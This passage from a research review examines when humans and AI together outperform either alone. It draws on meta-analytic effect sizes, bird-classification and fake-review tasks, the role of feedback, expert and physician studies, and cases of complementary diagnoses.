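Across a much wider range of experiments, the result depends heavily on whether the human or the AI is better at the task alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores.

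| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the pattern with two tasks and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. People classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90 per cent with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55 per cent accurate on their own and 69 per cent accurate with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's 73 per cent.

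Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. It may also matter that people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. When the AI is much stronger than they are, as in the study by Xu and colleagues, they have to accept nearly all its answers just to match it.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference across the experiments. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

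*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the systems in that analysis were classifiers that predate today's language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. But the loss reappeared when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers and extract the results for an update covering only generative AI. Across 171 comparisons, people and AI together scored 0.35 below the better of the two working alone. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments differed in many other ways, and dividing the work badly can be disastrous, as the questions about suspicious behaviour showed.

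People may also do badly because researchers rarely let them learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went. In experiments with explanations, human–AI teams that got this feedback tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), while teams without it did clearly worse (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). No experiment varied the feedback, so something else about these studies may explain the difference. Even if feedback is the cause, it is hardest to provide for questions whose answers are hard to check.

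### Experts

Experts don't always beat the AI, though they should do better than the lay participants in the two routing studies if people add most where they are strongest. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the majority verdict of 48 experts was right on 42 per cent of 89 research pitches in management, compared with 63 per cent for a pair of AI models trained for the task. The experts were right and the models wrong on 13 pitches, or 15 per cent. That is more room for improvement than Xu and colleagues found, but the paper doesn't give a way to identify those 13 in advance.

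Access to AI also doesn't necessarily help experts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The model is now old, but the trial shows that access to a strong model can leave experts' decisions almost unchanged. Underreliance seems more likely than overreliance to explain the small difference between the two groups of physicians.

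People and AI sometimes do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with a language model's recommendations outperformed the better of the two alone by about 10 per cent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than those from either alone, because the two made different mistakes. The researchers combined the diagnoses afterwards, so no physician had to decide whether to accept an AI's answer.
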